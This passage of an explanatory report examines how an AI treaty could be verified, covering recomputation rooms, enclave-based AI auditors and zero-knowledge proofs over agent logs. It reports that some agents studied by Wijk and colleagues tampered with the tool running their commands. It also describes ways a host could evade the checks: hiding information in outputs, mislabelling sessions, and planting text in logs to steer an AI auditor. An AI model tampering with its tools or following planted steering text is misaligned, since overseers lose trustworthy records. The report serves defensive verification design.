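| The AI chips that rerun the model | Neither side | The controller compares their output with the record |

The shared parts contain no processors. A simple splitter is two glass fibers fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. A one-way link has a laser at one end and a light detector at the other, and the host can watch for any signal going backwards.

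The verifier's computer could hide information in the color or timing of the light that carries the outgoing result. The host's equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at a time the verifier's computer does not control. A splitter returns a copy to the verifier's computer, which can confirm that the host did not alter the result.

The verifier's computer could still leak information by deliberately giving a wrong verdict. The computers would then disagree and produce no result, which would be a signal. Cankaya counts this as one bit per deliberate fault and proposes an agreed limit on faults. But a limit of ten faults allows more than ten bits, because the choice of which sessions fail also carries information. Ten faults spread over 14,866 evaluations could encode about 117 bits, or 15 characters of text. Wiping the computers' memory between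 sessions would restrict each signal to information about the session under evaluation.

Cankaya considers almost no leakage to the verifier acceptable, since even a few bits from this room could matter. The room may be as small as three server racks, which makes it easier to guard than a data center. But every monitored data center would need its own room, and each room is another place where a leak could occur. Using a few shared rooms instead would mean moving secret records out of the data centers.

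### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation, the rerun in step 6, works best if the same input always gives exactly the same output. AI chips round their numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. In ordinary 16-digit arithmetic, 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 1 equals 1 if the computer works from left to right, but 0 if it adds the 1 to −10²⁰ first. A tiny rounding difference can make a language model choose a different word, and the rest of its answer may then diverge.

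Auditors who accept approximate matches leave a cheating host room to hide information. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, examined two common programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers. Both gave repeatable outputs under fixed conditions and different ones when the conditions changed. The host therefore has to record:

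- the type of chip;
- the exact weights;
- how the chips divided the work;
- the software versions;
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step.

Only the last item, a single whole number, changes while the model is running. The verifier doesn't need the same chips to reproduce the output, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of workshop papers by its staff, who include Cankaya.

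So far, Cankaya has demonstrated this kind of emulation on Qwen3 4B, a small model with four billion parameters, using software he had not optimized for speed. If three computers each reran the 14,866 sampled sessions, they would need about 4.5 percent of the data center's computing power, assuming sessions of average size. If slower emulation took ten times as much computing, they would need 45 percent. Cankaya expects states and companies to accept a system that costs less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. Sampling single steps of the model's work instead of whole sessions would reduce the computing needed.

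### How much an output could hide

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a check of whether a permitted computation would probably have produced a randomly chosen output, without requiring an exact match. All traffic from the host's computers passes through a checkpoint that the verifier controls, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The host could have hidden the results of undeclared work in any part of the output that the permitted computation fails to predict.

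Information theory gives a way to measure that space. If the permitted computation assigns an output probability p, the output contains −log₂ p bits of unexplained information. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2ᴮ outputs can each have a probability of at least 2⁻ᴮ. A host limited to B unexplained bits can therefore choose among at most 2ᴮ outputs, so its choice can carry at most B bits.

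| Probability the permitted computation gives each token | Unexplained bits per token | Unexplained bits in a 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 (a pure guess) | 17.6 | 17,600 |

Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so a verifier cannot fully explain an output from the input alone. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) address this by giving the verifier the seed, the number that determines those random choices, so that the input nearly determines the output. They estimate how likely each token is to have come from the claimed model and use these estimates to limit how much a compromised server could hide in its answers. According to Cankaya, this limit is orders of magnitude lower than with earlier methods.

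If each of the 1,000,000 sessions sends 10,000 tokens out of the data center, and the permitted computation gives each token a 99 percent probability, the unexplained information comes to about 18 megabytes a quarter. Smuggling out a two-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 27,000 years, but 18 megabytes could hold about 90,000 research ideas of 200 characters each.

The host could also hide information in only a few outputs and hope that the verifier samples others. The chance of catching this would depend on the sample size in the same way as the chance of drawing a prohibited session.

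### Whose computer, in whose enclosure

The same paper proposes three ways to do the recomputation without exposing the host's data. An enclosure here is a guarded physical space, unlike an enclave, which is part of a chip.

In the first, the host's computer does the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls. The host's secrets stay on its own hardware, and the verifier can ensure that the computer uses only the committed inputs and gets no outside help. But the verifier cannot see what program is running, so it needs a test it can run from outside the computer. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* offers a possible test based on compartmentalization, a property that ordinary use of a model naturally has and frontier model training cannot have. The paper argues that no data center could pass its checks while doing such training, even with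 algorithms designed to cheat. Passing would not rule out small prohibited experiments.

In the second arrangement, the verifier's computer does the work inside an enclosure that the host controls. The verifier can trust the answer and examine the program, but the host's secrets are on a rival's hardware, and only the enclosure keeps them from leaking. Cankaya's evaluation room is similar but adds computers to cross-check the result.

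The third approach replaces the shared space with a zero-knowledge proof. The host proves that the computation was correct, and no verifier-controlled device handles the records. Such proofs still require far more computing power than the computation itself.

The paper ends with a rough plan for a prototype, and engineers have begun to build some of the parts. Amodo, a hardware firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is assembling a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

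### What a matching output leaves open

A successful recomputation proves that a given model and settings produce the recorded output from the recorded input. In an agent session, the model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Rerunning the model shows that it would have written that command after reading that text, but does not check the results of earlier commands.

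Some agents that Wijk and colleagues studied had tampered with the tool that runs their commands. Their sessions would pass this check, because the model did respond to the forged results. To catch the tampering, the evaluation room would also have to rerun the commands with the same files. If the agent had launched a long experiment, that could take far more computing power than rerunning the model.

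A matching output also doesn't show how much computing power the host used. The host could count lawful sessions twice, or it could submit code that contains useless calculations and then skip them, which Baker and colleagues consider harder to counter. Either trick would free chip time for the 200 prohibited sessions.

One partial defense is to fill a machine's memory with random data and immediately demand randomly chosen pieces back, to check that no room is left for a hidden program. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of a few hundred chips, and hours for its disks.

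Above all, recomputation does not show whether the work was allowed. Prohibited research on an approved model would pass step 6, so only the compliance test in step 7 could catch the 200 sessions. Checking a model against an approved list is simple and gives the same answer on every computer, but deciding what a session was for takes judgment, and Cankaya leaves open which software should do it. If that software is an AI model, the computers in the room could classify a borderline session differently, and the evaluation would end in a dispute.

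## AI auditors in enclaves that answer yes or no

An AI model could do the judging that Cankaya's evaluation room requires. Agentic Witnessing, a system proposed by Rowstron of the British research agency ARIA, runs a model inside an enclave. The model reads the host's files and answers the verifier's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The verifier never sees the files, and the enclave keeps nothing after the audit.

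Rowstron intends it for many kinds of audit, such as regulators checking a company's compliance or investors examining a company they may buy. His running example is scientific publishing, where reviewers want to check that an author's code does what the paper describes, but some authors cannot release the code. Attestation alone would not help the reviewers. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the owner of private software can use an enclave to prove that a program ran, but cannot prove that the program has a desirable property without showing the code. The survey describes a similar remedy, in which an AI model inside an enclave reads the code and releases only a score.

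### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the verifier wants to ask about the session in which an agent repaired a billing program. The host, the verifier and the auditor each run their own software.

1. The host commits to its files with a signed list of hashes.
2. The host issues a signed ticket with the time, a random number that it uses only once, and two limits. In Rowstron's example, the verifier may ask 40 questions, and the auditor may consult the files 50 times for each.
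3. The host starts the auditor in an enclave. The auditor's code is public, so both sides can inspect it beforehand. The auditor creates a fresh pair of keys, and the hardware signs an attestation that ties together a hash of the loaded program, the auditor's public key and the ticket.
4. The verifier compares the attestation with the hash of the program it inspected. If they match, and the host has approved the audit, the verifier connects directly to the auditor.
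5. The verifier asks a question, such as "Did the agent train a model?"
6. The auditor looks for the answer using three commands, which let it list the files, read one or search them. It has no other access to the host's systems.
7. The auditor answers. A simple filter blocks everything except the four permitted words, so a verifier that tricked the model into quoting a file would still receive nothing.
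8. The host signs a record of the exchange, and the auditor issues a certificate for the answer.

The verifier's software is also an AI agent. It breaks a broad question into narrow ones and uses each answer to choose the next question. It never receives the auditor's reasons, so it must base its verdict on the answers alone.

### The hash chain, the certificate and the sealed report

Each time the auditor consults the files, both sides update a hash that covers the whole conversation so far:

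H₀ = H(hash of the file list ‖ ticket)

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the auditor's i-th request and aᵢ is the host's reply. In the billing example, listing the files produces H₁, reading the prompt produces H₂ and reading the tool calls produces H₃. Both sides sign the current hash and compare it at every step. If the host later claimed that the auditor had never seen the tool calls, its version of the chain would not lead to the hash both had signed.

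The verifier receives a public certificate for each answer. To make it, the host signs the latest hash together with the answer and the number of questions asked so far. The auditor then signs the host's signature together with the question. The certificate shows that the attested program gave this answer after reading a fixed set of files, and that the host accepted the record.

At the end of the audit, the auditor also writes a private report containing every question, the full conversation and its reasoning. It encrypts the report with the host's public key, so only the host can decrypt it, and gives both sides a copy. Rowstron intends the report to protect the host, which could decrypt it in court to show how the auditor reached its conclusion. In a treaty dispute, the report might instead be the best evidence against a guilty host, and that host would refuse to decrypt it. The two sides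 could prevent this by splitting the decryption key among several states, as in the escrow arrangements.

The protocol does not show that the host supplied the right files, because the host lists the files itself when the audit begins and could prepare a folder with nothing incriminating in it. For agent logs, the auditor would also have to check each sampled session against the Merkle root that the host published earlier, which would require one inclusion path per session.

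Rowstron tested the design with two programs that search a mathematical model of a protocol for flaws. They found no way for the host to feed the auditor misleading data without leaving it in the signed chain, and no way for the verifier or an eavesdropper to obtain the files. The model assumes that the enclave works. It also doesn't rule out that a verifier could learn secrets through its permitted questions, though he calculates that 40 answers can reveal at most about 80 bits.

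### Twenty-one codebases and 21 wrong papers

For the main experiment, Rowstron chose 21 computer science papers with public code on GitHub and treated the code as private. The auditor used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The verifier's software sent the auditor five broad questions about each codebase. Rowstron then repeated all 21 audits, but each time gave the verifier one of the other 20 papers, chosen at random.

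| Question | Answers with the right paper | Answers with a wrong paper | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no | Should change |
| Is there good evidence that the code produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | Should change |
| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 of 21 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 of 21 |
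| Is all the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 of 21 |

The audits with the right paper took between 20 and 85 minutes and averaged 56. In each, the verifier's software asked between 23 and 54 narrow questions, and the auditor consulted the files between 204 and 1,046 times. Nearly all the time was spent waiting for the AI models. If an agent session took as long to audit as a codebase, seven auditors working around the clock could audit the 14,866 sampled sessions in a quarter, and about 425 could audit all 1,000,000.

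The system did well on the two factual questions. When given the right paper, it answered with a plain yes 37 times out of 42, and Rowstron inspected the other five answers and judged them correct. When given a wrong paper, it answered no all 42 times, but this second test was easy because a random paper usually describes an entirely different system. Rowstron came across a harder test by accident while auditing his own code. His draft paper described limits on the number of questions, which he had not yet programmed, and the audit reported that the limits were missing. If a host disguised prohibited research as maintenance, its description would also differ from the work, but one success on a cooperative author's code is little evidence that the auditor would notice.

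The other three questions do not depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of the 63 (29 percent) changed. Rowstron's figure of less than 20 percent also counts the 42 factual answers. Only six of the 21 codebases kept all three answers, and five switched between yes and no on the cryptography question. The verifier's software also chose its narrow questions again each time, so the auditor may not have caused all of the variation. Rowstron thinks the changed answers were mostly borderline and suggests asking for probabilities instead of a single word.

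He had Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, answer the same questions with full access to the code and papers, then compare its answers with the audit's. He did not check every answer by hand. Gemini CLI agreed with all 42 factual answers and disputed 11 of the other 63, though in three of those 11 it gave the same answer and found mistakes only in the reasons. The worst error was in the audit of a codebase called StreamBox. The audit correctly found that the code did not implement the paper, but still rated it complete and tested. Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty. Because Gemini CLI used the same Google model as the auditor, the two may share mistakes that this comparison missed.

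### What the prototype did not test

Rowstron emulated both the enclave and its attestation in the experiment because his computer's processor lacked the necessary feature. He expects a real enclave to add negligible delay compared with the time the AI model takes.

A bigger gap is that the model ran outside the emulated enclave, on Google's computers, and the auditor sent them whatever it needed from the files. This is harmless with public code, but no government would send its agent logs to a foreign company. Even with a real enclave, attestation would have covered only the program that forwarded the questions, not the model that answered them.

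Rowstron also describes a version in which a small, openly available model runs entirely inside the enclave. This would protect the files much better, but he did not measure how well the model would answer. He expects the companies behind the strongest models to start offering them inside enclaves. Bicakci (2026) notes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that Microsoft already has a service that runs language models this way, with a public policy listing the approved models and software.

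The filter on answers also doesn't hide how long they take. If "true" answers regularly took longer when the auditor had to read many files, the verifier could learn something about those files from the delay. Rowstron suggests holding every answer back for a fixed time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. At 20 minutes per answer, an audit of 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

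*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest earlier design to Agentic Witnessing. The design puts a developer's secret model in an enclave and runs an agreed set of tests on it, without an AI auditor.

The testing organization and a regulator first agree on the test program and its questions. An enclave starts from published software and creates a key. The developer encrypts its model so that only the enclave can decrypt it, and the testers do the same with their questions, because a developer who knew the questions could train the model on them. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. An attestation ties that result to the hashes of the model and the test, and goes into a public log. Customers who later use the model through another enclave can check that it is the same model that was tested.

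Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that they compressed to fit. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered knowledge, summarizing and toxic language. They also ran the tests without an enclave and on a graphics chip, which could hold a less compressed version.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
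|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself barely changed the scores, and most of the gap in the knowledge test came from compression. Running in the enclave cost 48 times as much per token as running on the graphics chip. The 21.7-fold overhead that Schnabl and colleagues report is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, relative to the graphics chip, and adding the enclave roughly doubled that cost. At 1.84 tokens a second, processing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours.

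Most of this overhead comes from running the model without a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as fivefold on graphics chips that support enclaves. Large models would need several such chips working together in one enclave, which was not yet possible in 2025.

A fixed test is easier to agree on than an AI auditor's judgment, and rerunning it gives similar results. It suits questions about a model, such as whether its score crosses an agreed threshold. The published hash would also help with recomputation, because the verifier could check that sampled sessions ran on the tested model. But a fixed test can't follow up on a suspicious detail in a log, and it doesn't show what an agent did with the model.

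### Logs written to mislead the auditor

As with a redacting model, the host could plant text in its files to steer the auditor. With Rowstron's hash list, the host must write such text before the audit begins, so it cannot adapt the text to the verifier's questions. The verifier can also ask the auditor whether the files contain any attempt at manipulation, although an auditor already steered by planted text might answer "false".

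Bicakci addresses the same risk in grant funding, where applicants might hide instructions to the AI model that scores their applications. In his design, which he has not built, software strips out hidden text and looks for phrases that resemble commands before the model reads an application. It records everything suspicious in the signed evidence, so nobody can remove it unnoticed. He accepts that new tricks would get past the software.

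This approach works poorly for agent logs. Instructions to an AI model are suspicious in a grant application because they don't belong there, but an agent's log is full of them, starting with the engineer's prompt. A filter that looked for commands would flag almost every lawful session.

### When the host owns the building

In 2025, researchers demonstrated practical attacks that extracted secrets from current enclaves but required physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues had assumed that an enclave's encrypted memory would keep physical attackers out. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a real fix would need changes to the processor's hardware, and until then machines in tightly guarded places, such as cloud companies' data centers, are safer.

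Enclave makers generally do not promise protection against attackers who tamper with the hardware. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a survey of the field, says the usual definition of an attacker includes someone who controls all the software on the machine but excludes someone who tampers with the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one maker's enclaves, points out that a cloud company's customers therefore trust it with physical access to the machines even though they distrust it as the operator of the software.

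A business that rents computers from a company with a reputation to protect can reasonably trust that company. Under a treaty, the building may belong to the state that the verifier suspects. Its guards would not stop an attack that their own government had ordered, and its engineers could practice on identical machines for months. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about monitoring chips in general, noting that chip security has mostly protected the user, who may be the attacker under monitoring. It adds that existing components would attract much more determined attacks if economic or military advantage depended on them.

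What an attacker would gain depends on where the enclave is:

- If the enclave is in the host's building, breaking it would reveal nothing new to the host, because the files are its own. But the host could extract the attestation key and certify audits that never took place.
- If the enclave is in the verifier's building, the host would find it much harder to forge answers, but the verifier could try to read the files.
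- If a cloud company runs the enclave, both sides have to trust the company and its government.

A verifier cannot tell from an attestation whether a genuine enclave is in a jointly guarded room or a government laboratory. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that an attestation does not identify the company running the machine.

Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker, which vouches for the keys that sign attestations. Bicakci warns that states with detailed knowledge of a processor's design may be able to forge attestations that ordinary attackers could not. Amazon, AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so China would have to believe that none of them would help Washington forge attestations.

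### Proposed remedies

O'Gara and colleagues suggest sealing the hardware in an enclosure with sensors that erase the secret keys if someone opens it. Existing protections of this kind mostly suit low-power devices such as smart cards, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts and need a way to shed the heat. In a large cluster, even rare false alarms would interrupt work. An audit would need far fewer machines, so a false alarm would only delay it.

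Using enclaves from several makers would make forgery harder, because the host would have to break more than one design. Schnabl and colleagues warn that this weakens secrecy, since breaking any one enclave is enough to leak the files. This drawback seems smaller for machines inside the host's own building, because the host already has the files and extra copies there would add little risk of a leak as long as no other state could reach the machines. O'Gara and colleagues also recommend varying chip designs and relying on regular replacement, so that a successful attack would work on fewer machines and for a shorter time.

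Bicakci wants an independent body to keep the list of approved programs, models and instructions used to check attestations. If the organization being audited kept the list, it could approve a more lenient auditor. A treaty could require both sides to sign every change to the list.

None of these measures removes the need to guard the machine. The two sides could put the enclave in a room like Cankaya's, with the verifier's own guards and seals. But if computers that nobody had tampered with disagreed anywhere near as often as the subjective answers changed in Rowstron's experiment, neither side could tell an attack from an ordinary mismatch.

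## Zero-knowledge proofs about logs

The host can compute a zero-knowledge proof about its records on its own machines and send the verifier only the proof, which the verifier checks against the published Merkle root. Enclaves, guarded rooms and key holders, by contrast, all put the records within reach of something the host does not fully control. Neither side has to trust a chip maker, because the proof's security rests on mathematical assumptions.

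For agent logs, the host would prove a statement of this form: "I hold a log that matches this published commitment, and this rule, applied to it, gives 'compliant'." *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving how someone trained a type of statistical model, lists three properties that such a proof needs:

- Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier always accepts the proof.
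- Soundness means that a host without such a log cannot get a proof accepted, except by an absurdly unlikely stroke of luck.
- Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

### The color-blind inspector

A classic example shows how the last two properties can hold together. The host has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. The inspector is color-blind and suspects they are the same color. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The host then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same color, the host could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in 20 straight rounds is about one in a million.

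The inspector still doesn't know which ball is red. She knew every correct answer in advance because she did the swapping, so she could have written out all 20 rounds alone. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced an equally convincing record without the host, since the verifier then cannot have learned anything about the secret from the record.

Proofs about data also rely on random questions. The host writes every step of a calculation into a long table, encodes the table as polynomials and commits to them. The rules of the calculation become equations between polynomials, which the verifier checks at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the table has about a million rows and the verifier can choose among 2¹²⁴ points, a false table has at most about one chance in 2 × 10³¹ of passing. The host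 mixes random numbers into the table so that the few values it reveals disclose nothing about the data.

In practice, a hash of everything the host has sent so far can replace the verifier's random choices. The host can then produce the whole proof in one go, and third states can check it too.

### Proving that experiments stayed under a cap

Suppose the agreement caps the computing power that a host may spend on training experiments each quarter. The host adds a tag to the compute field of every session, such as "training experiment" or "software maintenance". With only four sessions and a cap of 100 chip-hours, the hidden table would look like this:

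| Session | Tag | Chip-hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer service | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Training experiment | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | Software maintenance | 5 | 60 |
| 4 | Training experiment | 30 | 90 |

Each row follows the rule Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ × cᵢ, where cᵢ is the number of chip-hours and tᵢ is 1 for a training experiment and 0 for anything else.

The host must show that its total of 90 chip-hours is below 100 without revealing the total. It writes the gap of 10 as seven binary digits, 0001010. The proof requires every digit b to satisfy b × (1 − b) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, such as 2,130,706,433, so a gap of −10 would become 2,130,706,423. That is too large for seven binary digits, which can only represent numbers from 0 to 127. The verifier learns that suitable digits exist, but not what they are. The rule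 must also limit the chip-hours of each session, or the host could enter a number so large that the total wraps around to a small one.

The proof also has to tie the tags and chip-hours to the committed log. For the 1,000,000 sessions in the example, this means recomputing about five million hashes inside the proof. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, estimates the computation needed to prove a hash and the speed of a graphics chip. By these estimates, one chip would need about 21 hours to prove all the hashes if the log used SHA-256, and about six minutes if it used a hash function designed for such proofs. A data center could easily do either once a quarter.

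However, the proof does not detect false tags. If the host tagged its 200 prohibited sessions as software maintenance, the running total would skip them and the proof would still pass. Soundness only prevents the host from proving false statements about what the log contains, and the statement about the tagged sessions would still be true.

Further proofs could make false tags less useful. The host could prove that no session with another tag used more than ten chip-hours, which would force it to split prohibited experiments into small pieces. It could also prove that the chip-hours of all sessions add up to the reading on a meter that both sides trust. The host would then have to log the 200 sessions or inflate the chip-hours of lawful ones, but it could still give the 200 sessions false tags.

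### Which questions have a formula

| Question | What the host would have to prove | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Did experiments stay below the cap? | The total is no larger than the cap | Good |
| Did every session use an approved model? | The hash of each model is on the list | Good |
| Did the agreed meter produce every compute figure? | Each figure has a valid signature | Good |
| Does an agreed classifier pass every session? | The classifier's full calculation | Possible for a small classifier |
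| Did the logged model write the logged text? | The model's full calculation | Possible but expensive |
| Did any session develop a new training method? | No agreed formula exists | None |

The first three questions need only sums, comparisons, lookups and signature checks. A classifier is an AI model, so proving its output requires proving every multiplication it performed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the DeepProve system can prove up to 174 tokens a minute on one server for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. If proving that a model read a token takes as long as proving that it wrote one, a session of 10,000 tokens would take about 57 minutes at that rate. In a quarter, seven servers could process the 14,866 sampled sessions, and about 440 could process all 1,000,000.

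Human reviewers see more records as they check more sessions, but zero-knowledge proofs can cover every session without exposing more records than if they covered only a few. Computing power limits how many sessions the proofs can cover, and the proven answers can still leak information.

But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and would be far worse at interpreting a research log than the models that Rowstron and OpenAI's reviewers used. The host also has to run the classifier itself, so the verifier cannot keep the classifier secret. A guilty host could therefore test wordings on it beforehand, as it could with a summarizing model.

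The verifier could make this harder by choosing its question after the host has committed to the logs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a developer first commits to its training data and weights. Auditors can then request the result of any function of the data and weights, and a proof that the result is correct. A treaty could apply the same idea to logs, as long as the host had the right to refuse functions that would reveal its secrets.

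No such function exists for the last question in the table. Whether a training method is new depends on what others have already done and on how different a method must be to count as new. The two sides could agree to use a model to classify methods, but the proof would then show only that the model's output was "no". Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect verification of a technical rule does not show whether the rule serves its purpose.

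### What it costs to prove a model's work

If the host might have logged the wrong model, a proof that a session used an approved model must show that this model produces the logged output from the logged input, not just that the logged model is on a list. Rerunning the model checks this quickly, but a proof takes far longer. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are fast because they use short, rounded numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The proof must also cover every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion parameters took about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, which the software had to work through one layer at a time.

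Several groups have published proving times for inference (running a finished model), including Qu, Sun and colleagues in *zkGPT* (2025), Anthropic with FlashProve, and Solberg in *Sable* (2026). VeriLoRA and the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) prove single steps of fine-tuning (a small amount of further training). *zkLLMPoT* (2026) skips the training steps and proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on text chosen by an auditor.

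| System | What it proved | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | One inference of GPT-2, probably on 32 tokens | 21.8 seconds | Server without a graphics chip |
| FlashProve | The next token after a 1,024-token prompt, for a model with 400 billion parameters | 58.8 seconds | One H100 |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, for a model with 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds | One RTX PRO 6000 |
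| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | One A100 |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | Two to four graphics chips |
| zkLLMPoT | The main operations in scoring 512 tokens, for a model with 13 billion parameters | 130.6 seconds | One A100 |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in security, precision and input length. The FlashProve time comes from *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. Judging by the speed Solberg cites, processing 24 prompts together cuts the proving time to roughly nine seconds per prompt. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but it comes from a blog post that was not peer-reviewed.

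Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that rate, proving the 14,866 sampled sessions would take 61 to 74 percent as much computing power as the whole data center used that quarter, assuming the data center did nothing but run models. Rerunning the same sample on Cankaya's three computers would take about 4.5 percent. If the host could spare 10 percent for proofs, it could cover about 2,000 sessions, which would have only a 33 percent chance of including at least one of the 200 prohibited sessions.

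Sable is also not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a few values from inside the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a secret model, which FlashProve hides. At one proof per sampled session, the verifier would have that many proofs after two quarters. He therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

But both systems are meant for customers, who already know the prompt and the answer and want to be sure which model they paid for. A treaty verifier must not see either text, so the host would have to keep both hidden while proving that they match the hashes in its log. This should add little computation, since hashing a session's text takes far less than running the model.

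A bigger obstacle is that the host would have to change how it runs its models. Sable can only prove the computations of a version that uses exact whole-number arithmetic, and such a proof would not cover sessions that ran on the original. For one model that Solberg tested, the whole-number version's preferred next token matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time, and it scored 1.4 points lower on a standard knowledge test.

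Faster methods give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that reveals only a random path through the model's calculation. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge prover, on a model with seven billion parameters. However, each proof contains some of the model's weights.

### A proposal for frontier training runs

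A proof of training can hide a host's data and finished weights but still reveal a new training method that the host wants to protect. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the public part of such a proof usually encodes the training process, which is often a trade secret.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a solution in June 2026. They keep the description of the training method private and publish only its hash, while a public checking program works for any description. Their protocol has four steps:

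1. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of the method, the data and the starting weights. It can also commit to a public cap on total computing power.
2. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results. Taps on the cables between servers hash the traffic.
3. The auditor picks a training step and some random positions in its results. The developer reruns that step from stored weights.
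4. The developer proves that the values at those positions match the hashes and follow from the hidden method. The proof also adds the step's computing power to a running total and checks the total against the cap.

Checking only randomly chosen positions greatly reduces the work of the proof. If a developer had altered 1 percent of the values in a result, the chance that 4,605 random positions would miss all of them is 10⁻²⁰. By the paper's estimate, this cuts the work of proving one step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B by a factor of about 100,000. Proving that step would still take 1,024 graphics chips about seven hours. Checking a mix of mostly small samples throughout a $100 million training run would cost about $326,000.

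The paper's central requirement is that verification slow training by no more than a single-digit percentage. Earlier estimates were far higher. By the paper's account, Baker and colleagues put the overhead at about 500,000 times the training computation. The paper bases its own figure partly on measurements from eight H100s training a Llama model with seven billion parameters. Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable slowed training by 1.6 percent for sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 percent for sequences of 8,192. The current hashing code added 1.6 to 3.3 percent, which the paper projects can be reduced to between 0.5 and 1.5 percent. The highest measured slowdowns add up to 11.5 percent, so meeting the requirement for long sequences depends on that reduction.

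The proving times and costs are estimates, and the paper does not report a working prover. According to the paper, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation a model uses to learn from its errors, for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use. The paper identifies producing one as the riskiest part of its plan, and failure would mean redesigning the protocol. It estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years.

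Even a working version would be better suited to verifying large training runs than research, because the taps capture only traffic between servers. A typical server holds eight chips, enough for many of the experiments behind new algorithms. A developer could run such an experiment on a single server without sending anything through the taps, so the only record would be the developer's own hashes.

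### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Nuclear arms control offers a physical version of the color-blind inspector. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that an item matches a warhead the inspector already accepts as genuine, perhaps one she picked at random from a deployed missile.

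A source sends neutrons through each object, and detectors behind it count those that get through. The counts alone would reveal details of the design, so the host preloads each detector with the missing part of an agreed total. If 300 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead at some position, and the agreed total is 1,000, the host preloads 700. Every detector then ends up at about 1,000, which the inspector already knew.

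The host could cheat by preloading different counts for a fake. To prevent this, the host supplies two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. A host that had prepared a special set for the fake would get caught half the time. If it tried this in ten tests, each with new detectors, its chance of never being caught would be about one in a thousand.

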